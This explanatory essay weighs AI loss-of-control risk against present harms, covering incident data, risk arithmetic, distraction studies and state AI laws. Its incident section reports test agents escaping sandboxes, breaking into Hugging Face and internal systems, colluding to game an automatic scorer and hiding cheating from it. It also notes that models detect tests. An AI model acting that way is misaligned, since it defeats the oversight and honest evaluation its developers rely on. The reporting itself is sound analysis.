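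The two sides would also want different things from an audit. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields care about testing and about understanding how AI reaches its decisions. But ethics researchers mostly look for unfair outcomes and for explanations that the people affected can use, while safety researchers look for misuse, unreliability and capabilities that nobody can control. Checking whether a model deceives its developer requires different skills from testing a hiring tool for bias, and probably requires access to the model before release. None of the 59 papers that combined the fields dealt with making AI robust against attacks, compared with about a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field. Both sides may support a bill that requires only "independent audits", then disagree when a regulator has to decide what the auditors should test.

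The hardest question is what should happen when a model fails. The joint essay calls for audits but doesn't say whether a bad result should block a release. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, an approach Narayanan and Kapoor reject. In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* team that nobody has solved alignment and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. But the *AI 2027* team expects other methods of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to help.

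If *AI 2027* is right, publishing an alarming audit won't be enough, and someone must have the power to stop the release, as the three frontier bills in Congress would allow. Better reporting would give that person more evidence, but it wouldn't settle how much evidence should be enough to justify stopping it.

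## How serious and how likely each kind of harm is

How readily a regulator should stop a release depends partly on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. The evidence on loss of control improved greatly in 2026, because three AI developers admitted that their models had broken into real computer systems during testing. Nobody lost control of an AI permanently. There is far more evidence of present harms, but much of it is news stories, and nobody has a good count of the harms.

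Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, it was capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing around it got in the way. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he says that all three conditions were present in the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

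### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the infrastructure behind its live service. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the system was its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the system accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

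OpenAI (2026) says it was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and had relaxed the safeguards that normally limit hacking to measure the most the models could do. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

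OpenAI published a technical report in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

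OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Around late May, an internal team noticed agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, agents began another break-in that eventually gave them administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

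The breach was still far from a permanent loss of control. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the agents, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype. The breach therefore doesn't meet the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, unless the clean-up counts as extremely costly. Under the UN panel's looser definition, humans have lost control if they cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. OpenAI's staff could probably have stopped the agents in June, but they misjudged what they were seeing, so it's debatable whether their control was reliable.

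Some people object to describing the breach this way. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that some experts think OpenAI is wrongly blaming the technology. A critic quoted by Common Dreams complains that words like "rogue" lead people to mistake a faulty reward function for autonomy. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

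An AI system can be dangerous without malice. The agents may well have had none, and OpenAI is certainly responsible for what it built and how it tested it. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools weren't working. The agents may therefore have learned this behavior from a faulty reward, and a more capable agent that behaved the same way would be harder to stop.

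METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, used about 1,300 transcripts to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments helped each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They worked hard to hide their cheating from the scorer, but rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

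That is somewhat reassuring, but the investigators looked almost entirely at one week in July, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards had worked. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to help analyse the transcripts, and Platformer quotes them as saying they could not rule out that it had lied.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, found the breach far more severe than expected, partly because agents often helped the group even when this didn't benefit their own tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes Cotra as saying that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was describing how much of the path to a takeover the agents had covered, not the probability of one. The rest of the path might be much harder, since the agents would have had to keep going after people noticed them and tried to shut them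 down.

### Other incidents and a harder test

Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports, so the problem can't be put down to carelessness at OpenAI alone. Something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. On 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.

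AISI says agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later traced the incident to alignment failures in Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. AISI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour and given the model internet access, so the incident reveals little about how often the public version would act this way. But it does show that even an organisation that specialises in these dangers can be taken by surprise. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attempted one kind of unsanctioned attack in simulations more often than the company's earlier models, so this tendency isn't simply disappearing as models improve.

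In December AISI published results on what models can do when someone does ask them to attack. It used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers can safely attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range, Zero Energy, as the network of a fictional research company, with serious defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

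The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. No security staff were watching the network, and one important Windows protection was off. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

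The models in this test did what AISI told them to do, so the test is evidence of their ability but not of any wish to escape. It still matters for loss of control, because an escaped agent would need computers to run on, and unattended networks now look easy to take over. Nobody has shown that an agent could stay on those computers while skilled people tried to remove it, and skilled people at Hugging Face did succeed in removing one.

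Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will become about as good at hacking as OpenAI's prototype. OpenAI could deactivate the prototype, but no developer can deactivate copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

### Why experts disagree so much

The latest *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, came out in February 2026, five months before the breach. According to a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the report says loss of control might occur if AI systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down, but experts differ widely on how likely this is. The report's press release adds that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Bengio told Transformer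 that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

The experts still disagreed after the breach. Cotra saw it as more than halfway to a takeover, while Gary Marcus still called talk of extinction by 2030 absurd. The UN panel declined to predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

One reason for this spread is that a permanent catastrophe requires four things to go wrong in turn. An agent has to pursue an aim that nobody intended, and then escape the environment where its developer put it. People must then fail to stop it, and be unable to recover from the result. The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that the first two steps can happen, at least when developers have relaxed the safeguards, but they provide little evidence about the last two.

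Suppose two experts now regard the first two steps as certain to happen eventually. If one gives each of the two remaining steps a 1 in 10 chance, the overall chance of catastrophe is 1%. If the other gives each a 1 in 100 chance, it is 0.01%. These numbers are invented, but they show how experts who agree on everything observed so far can still reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

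### Counting the harms that have already happened

The AI Incident Database, probably the best-known collection of harms from AI, groups news reports by incident. Contributors submit the reports, and volunteer editors review them. In January 2025 the database contained 869 incidents, based on 4,406 media reports, so that count doesn't include the Grok images or any of the break-ins of 2026.

The figure was also much too low when it was new, because a harm can get into the database only if someone notices it and a journalist writes about it. Applicants rejected by a hiring filter usually don't know why. One tutor whom iTutorGroup turned away found out only by applying twice. Harms that build up slowly, such as the loss of decent jobs, are less likely to make the news because they are harder to trace to a cause.

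The number of incidents also doesn't measure how much harm they did. One entry describes a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, and another describes a Google image search for "CEO" in which the first woman to appear was a Barbie doll. Each counts as one incident, as would the rejection of more than 200 tutors or the creation of three million sexualised images.

The database is more useful for comparing kinds of harm. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used it to check whether the risks developers mention match the incidents recorded. They collected about 460,000 model cards, documents that describe AI models, from Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections were unfilled templates. The researchers used an AI model to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the completed sections. That figure includes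 many repeats, because developers often copy the risk section of another card. The researchers then sorted both the mentions and the incidents into seven categories.

| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limitations of the AI system | 37% | 24% |
| Fraud, manipulation and other malicious use | 4% | 22% |
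| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers wrote a lot about bias and technical faults, which account for about half of the recorded incidents, but very little about malicious use, which accounts for more than a fifth. Most of the malicious use was fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, such as deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars. Rao and colleagues think experts overlook such harms because the harms depend on how people choose to use a model, which is hard to predict from the model itself. This gap is a reason to doubt that developers' own lists of risks are a good guide for legislators.

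Academic researchers did better on malicious use, which made up 17% of the 967 risks in a repository drawn from their work. Social, economic and environmental harm made up 18%, a far larger share than developers gave it. Only 4% of recorded incidents fall into that category, but it includes many of the slow harms that the news tends to miss, so the researchers' figure may be more accurate than the incident database's.

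Cases of an AI pursuing its own goals, which are classed as system failures, made up less than 1% of developers' mentions and less than 1% of incidents. Someone who wants to put present harms first could reasonably cite these figures, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the data ended before agents like OpenAI's existed and because a count of past incidents is a poor guide to rare disasters. For example, the space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* exploded in 1986.

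Present harms are also growing. The *International AI Safety Report* found that criminals increasingly use deepfakes for fraud, and that sexual images made without the subject's consent are becoming more common.

### Putting both on one scale

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-wrote the rebuttal of *Nature*'s editorial, uses *Challenger* to explain the rule behind the rebuttal, that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) concludes that those who warn of extinction need only show that it isn't extremely unlikely, while those who want to dismiss it need very strong grounds.

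For a crude idea of how low the risk should be, Price looks to commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights. (It isn't obvious what would correspond to a flight. It could be the release of a model, or a year of everyone's AI research.)

Price's rule is about which risks deserve attention. Legislators also have to decide how to divide money and staff among the risks that do, and for that they need to know how much good a policy would do. A simple way to compare policies is:

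expected harm averted per unit of effort = (fall in probability × size of the loss) ÷ effort

In an example with invented numbers, a government can pay 100 inspectors for ten years, or 1,000 inspector-years. The inspectors could check hospital software for a fault that would kill 10,000 people over the decade if it went undetected. Their work would reduce the chance of that happening from 90% to 60%. This 30-point reduction would avert 3,000 expected deaths, or 3 per inspector-year.

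The inspectors could instead work at frontier AI developers, to prevent a loss of control that would kill 10 million people. If the chance of this over the decade is 0.1% and inspection reduces it by a tenth, the probability falls by 0.01 percentage points. That averts 1,000 expected deaths, or 1 per inspector-year, so the inspectors should go to the hospitals.

| Use of the inspectors (invented numbers) | Chance without inspection | Chance with inspection | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths averted per inspector-year |
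|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software | 90% | 60% | 10,000 | 3 |
| Frontier AI, low risk | 0.1% | 0.09% | 10 million | 1 |
| Frontier AI, ten times the risk | 1% | 0.9% | 10 million | 10 |
| Frontier AI, ten times the risk but a tenth of the effect | 1% | 0.99% | 10 million | 1 |

If loss of control is ten times as likely, frontier inspectors avert 10 deaths per inspector-year, more than hospital inspectors do. If it is ten times as likely but inspection removes only a hundredth of the risk, hospital inspectors again avert more. The hospital figure could also be wrong. If hospital inspectors were only a tenth as effective, they would avert 0.3 deaths per inspector-year, fewer than frontier inspectors would avert even at the lower probability of loss of control.

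Two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about where to send inspectors if one of them doubts that inspection works. The public argument focuses more on the probability of disaster than on how much a law would change that probability, although both matter equally to the result.

A large enough loss can outweigh a very low probability. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, inspectors at the frontier developers would only have to lower its probability by about 1 in 2.7 million to save as many lives on average as the hospital inspectors. Counting the people who would otherwise have been born makes the required reduction even smaller. This is why some people who think extinction is very unlikely still want to prioritize preventing it.

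The example is simpler than real choices because both policies prevent deaths. To compare frontier inspection with a rule against biased hiring software, someone would have to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death. The formula also leaves out who bears the harm. People who give priority to the worst-off would want to add a weight for that, but choosing the weight would be a moral judgement that can't be settled with incident data.

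### Can such uncertain numbers guide law?

Critics can reply that this arithmetic makes guesses look more precise than they are. If a tenfold change in the probability reverses the ranking, and experts' estimates differ by more than that, legislators could justify almost any policy by choosing an expert whose estimate supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of estimates that reasonable people can reject.

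Price answers that decision-makers often have to rely on rough and disputed probabilities. After the loss of *Challenger*, NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Too few shuttles had flown before the launch to settle the matter, but NASA still had to decide whether to go ahead. Doing nothing about AI is also a decision, and it relies on a guess that the risk is low.

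This is a good reply to anyone who wants to leave out uncertain risks altogether, but it doesn't make the guesses any better. The comparison also makes the people guessing seem better informed than they are. As Price acknowledges, the engineers who warned about *Challenger* had designed the part that failed. Nobody has comparable knowledge of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

A related objection is "Pascal's mugging": if a tiny chance of a huge loss is enough to justify action, anyone can demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price thinks this is a reasonable objection in general, and would answer it by considering the expertise of the people giving the warning. But he thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give are "very far from tiny". Worried experts do give such probabilities, but others think the risk may be negligible. The stronger answer since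 July 2026 is that the early steps towards a loss of control are no longer merely hypothetical.

How much evidence a law needs also depends on how much harm it does if the feared risk isn't real. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having because missing a real one is much worse, while courts let some guilty people go because punishing the innocent is so bad. A duty to report incidents is like the doctors' caution, since a safe developer loses little by complying. A ban on open-weight models is more like a conviction and needs better evidence, because it takes something valuable from many people who have done nothing wrong.

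Some of the data could improve. Nobody can count the AI takeovers a rule has prevented, but a regulator could count how often agents escape their test environments before and after the rule takes effect, much as aviation authorities learn from near misses. That would give at least a rough idea of whether the rule works. The count would become less informative as agents got better at hiding, because a drop could mean either that fewer were escaping or that fewer were being caught.

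## Whether talk of loss of control draws attention from present harms

In 2023, critics often argued that talking about loss of control, even if the danger is real, could lead people to neglect the job applicants, patients and suspects whom AI already harms. They usually made this complaint in a sentence or two of an interview or editorial. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and then tried to refute it. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and so has a stake in the answer.

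### The argument in steps

By existential risk they mean mainly human extinction. In their version, the argument goes like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
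   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist in the future.
2. If this talk has those effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but this version of the argument depends on all four effects, which is more than the critics need to show. If talk of extinction used up legislators' time, it would be a distraction even if it attracted no investment. Disproving one effect would therefore defeat the formal argument without answering most of the complaint.

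Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does, since it both attracted investors and made people worry about extinction. ChatGPT probably was the main cause, but investment can have more than one, and a lack of evidence that talk of extinction attracted money doesn't show that it attracted none. Their better argument is that more investment needn't draw attention from present harms, because some of it could pay for work on them.

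They point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside executives. They add that executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have long dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. But the signatures don't show who gets to talk to legislators. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and found that the technology industry dominated the testimony. However, the count of industry witnesses appears to include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who are mainly known as academics.

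Leach's findings support the critics on who was in the room, but not on what drew attention away from present harms. Witnesses and senators kept returning to three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and it should advance American values against China's. None of these is a warning about extinction. Stuart Russell, who does give such warnings, contributed to the first idea by valuing human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. IBM's representative asked Congress to regulate specific uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are present harms by any definition. (Leach was looking for beliefs about progress and the public interest, so someone looking for talk of extinction might have found more of it. Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple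 of years away.)

Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive as evidence that companies don't steer discussion towards the future. In 2024 he called the Gemini model's biased images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This is weak evidence, because a company has to answer for an embarrassing product whatever it would prefer to discuss. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) studied OpenAI's publications and web pages. "Safety" language on the web pages increased fivefold in 2023–2024, while ethics never became an organising theme across the material as a whole. That fits the critics' claim somewhat better, although OpenAI also uses "safety" for harmful content and unreliable products.

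On politicians, the paper notes that Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. The veto shows what one governor rejected, but not how the legislature had spent its time. Newsom also signed SB 53 eight months after the paper appeared.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the linking premise. They argue that attention is not always zero-sum, since worry about extinction may lead people to look harder at AI in general. But they concede that there could be "some" distraction. For example, a developer might have to choose between removing biased material from its training data and doing something more useful against extinction. This concession is significant because any amount of distraction would make the argument's conclusion true. The remaining dispute is over how much distraction there is, and settling it requires data.

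Swoboda and colleagues take their data from a review that Grunewald wrote in 2023, a few months after the warnings about extinction made headlines. Google searches for well-known AI ethics researchers and organisations had mostly held steady or risen. The Ford Foundation had kept funding critics of the industry, giving $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, that August. The one sign of crowding out was that three of the four sessions on risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit dealt with subjects related to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally concentrates on global risks. The review was a reasonable first look, but foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so it came too early to detect a slow shift in their priorities.

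### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, who ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. The first, in February, had 3,000 participants in the United States, and the second, in May, had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. In June they recruited another 4,800 Americans to check the earlier results.

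Participants saw five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated possible outcomes on up to three measures. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Because that question mixes two things, the second experiment asked separately about "likelihood", the chance of an outcome within ten years, and "impact", how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

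The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance, so they adjusted the p-value upwards.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
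| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
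| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Any changes in their concern about immediate harms were mostly increases. In the third experiment, participants in every group rated AI as both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

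The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second experiment, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. Its p-value was well below the usual cut-off of 0.05 before adjustment and just above it afterwards. Adjusting p-values guards against false alarms, but it also makes a harmful side effect easier to dismiss when the question is whether one exists.

The third experiment is a better reason to doubt the fall, because it showed a slight rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as 0.42 points looks unlikely among Americans. A small fall is still possible, since a plain average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and nobody repeated the test in Britain.

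The paper's title says that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms, which slightly overstates these results. Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### Which messages move people

People can worry about something without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

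Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six. The paper also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the 2023 statement, then rose in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

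If warnings of extinction move people so little, they are unlikely to have drawn much public attention away from jobs and children. But the test forced people to rank themes, so one had to come last, and it didn't measure whether hearing about one theme made people care less about another. It also took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and that break-in may have made loss of control feel less abstract.

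The researchers have an interest in the result, since they work for campaigning and policy organisations, take the risk of extinction seriously, and want to use everyday worries to build demand for rules that would also reduce the largest risks. Someone who cares mainly about present harms might welcome the help, or might suspect that campaigners will lose interest in chatbots and children once they have the frontier law they want.

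### News coverage

Critics also say that talk of extinction takes up space in the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported harms or risks from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and a third covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7% covered existential risks, and 2% covered environmental harm.

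These percentages are rough. An AI model sorted the articles, and its agreement with human readers was mediocre, so the researchers reported only the six categories it handled best. Many paywalled newspapers are also missing. Still, the gap between 7% and 50% is too big for sorting errors to explain easily.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, found that 36% of articles on AI's harms in right-wing American outlets covered discrimination or toxic content, a larger share than in left-wing outlets. But some of those articles were complaints that Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour, or that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets were more likely to write about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. A count of articles on "discrimination" therefore overstates how much coverage the critics'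 concerns receive.

A low share for extinction doesn't prove that it displaced nothing, since the other harms might have had even more coverage without it. Changes over time are more informative. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers, published up to October 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, pieces about concrete, short-term risks increased more than pieces about long-term or existential ones. In total there were 31 of the former and 11 of the latter. Politicians wrote none of the 11, and a single mathematician wrote four. (One of the researchers had written a piece in the sample whose title says that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. A colleague classified it.)

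Coverage of loss of control and of present harms could both grow because AI was taking up more of the news. Simon, in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, found that AI featured in about 10% of coverage across more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026, while climate change lagged far behind. Talk of AI takeover could therefore be crowding out subjects unrelated to AI, if it is crowding out anything. But Simon's comparison can't show whether climate coverage would have been higher without AI.

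These studies of news coverage of AI's harms all end before the summer and autumn of 2026, when loss of control returned to the headlines. The coverage was mostly about jobs and deepfakes in 2024 and may be quite different now.

### Research money

Both sides have rich supporters. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites a 2024 press report that the Future of Life Institute had received more than $600 million for work on existential risk. On the other side, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, have committed $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, an initiative that supports work on AI's effects on labour, democracy, education and the arts (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). According to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the money has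 begun to reach groups such as TechEquity, which campaigns on economic harms from technology.

These totals make it hard to argue that concern about extinction has deprived other work of money. The concern may even have increased funding for that work, if foundations responded to the publicity by backing the people they thought it neglected. But the totals cover different periods and purposes, and they don't show what any donor would otherwise have done.

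*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that past grant programmes, such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, mainly supported technical work on alignment. A paper based only on computation can cost less than $1,000, whereas a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A funder that wants many papers for its money will tend to choose computational work, and might neglect studies of how chatbots affect children even if nobody there worried about extinction. Anyone who blames this imbalance on such worries would have to show that the alignment money came out of budgets for studying people.

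### Legislators

Parliamentary records contain examples for both sides. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights that privacy, algorithmic bias and unemployment were "mundane issues" beside the bigger ones of existential risk and suffering. Critics fear that legislators will adopt this kind of ranking. But the chair of a UK Parliament inquiry into large language models chose to look at "the here and now" over the next three years.

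The two subjects also come up together in parliamentary debates. In one debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament, an MP quoted several warnings of extinction, including the 2023 statement, and another MP, Julie Minns, then used the point about risk to raise a different problem. In another exchange on the site, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use, where equality law already applies to decisions about jobs and credit. Sarah Russell, an MP and equality lawyer, replied that she knew of no British cases on the kind of algorithmic bias she had in mind. The government was aware of present harms here, but its faith in existing law may have been a reason to do little about them.

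A few exchanges can't show what Parliament as a whole does. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes a larger count of British parliamentary speeches about AI, but its data cover 2015 to 2022 and end just before the period that matters most.

### What would test the critics' claim

Participants in the headline experiments read five headlines once, which is very different from hearing about extinction for three years. The experiments also measured ordinary people's worry, whereas critics are mostly concerned about what legislators, funders and journalists do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. A senator might remain just as worried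 about biased hiring software and still use the only free hearing date to discuss AI takeover.

A better test would follow institutions over several years. For each kind of harm, researchers could record every month from 2021 onwards how many hours legislative committees spent on it, how much money foundations gave and how many articles newspapers published. They could then see what changed after a burst of attention to extinction. The 2023 statement would be a better choice than the Hugging Face breach, because the breach was itself news about a harm that had already happened.

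Researchers would also need a comparison group, since ChatGPT raised interest in every kind of AI risk at about the same time. For example, they could compare legislators whose committees held a hearing on loss of control with legislators with similar records whose committees did not. If talk of loss of control distracts from present harms, the first group should afterwards propose fewer bills and ask fewer questions about AI in hiring, credit or policing than the second. If worry about one AI risk spreads to others, the first group should propose more bills and ask more questions on these subjects.

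The results would have to be in hours and dollars as well as percentages. Suppose a committee spends 10 hours a year on AI, all on present harms, and later spends 15 hours on present harms and 30 on loss of control. Present harms now get five more hours a year, although their share has fallen from 100% to a third.

An experiment could establish cause and effect more firmly. Researchers could randomly split a group of legislative staff and journalists in half, offer one half regular briefings on loss of control for a year and the other half briefings on an unrelated subject, and compare what the two halves worked on afterwards. Few legislatures have enough members for such an experiment to detect a small effect, so it would probably have to include several US states.

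## Whether frontier laws displace other protections

A frontier law could displace other protections by taking up legislators' time or by cancelling those protections in its text. That time is hard to measure, but several organisations count the laws that legislators pass. If frontier laws crowded out other protections, places that took up frontier legislation should have passed fewer laws on hiring, health care or chatbots, and the counts show little sign of this. Cancellation is the more serious worry, because in June 2026 two members of Congress proposed a frontier bill that might have overridden state laws on automated decisions and children's chatbots.

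### What the states have passed

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 159 state AI laws in 2025 and 109 more in 2026 up to 1 July. Only two of these 268, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were full frontier laws. Illinois legislators had passed a third, SB 315, which adds yearly outside audits. Connecticut had adopted only one part of such a law, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

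States passed many more laws on other subjects. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 new AI laws that year, 67 of them on deepfakes. Other trackers report different totals because they define an AI law differently. Two states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, according to Brennen, and 14 passed such laws or similar ones in the first half of 2026. At least six laws in that half-year restricted health insurers' use of AI. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts 20 states with new AI laws affecting health care. For employment, the best figures cover bills, most of which fail. In the sample behind Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), 9.6% of bills dealt with employment and 8.8% with health, compared with 2.9% with frontier models.

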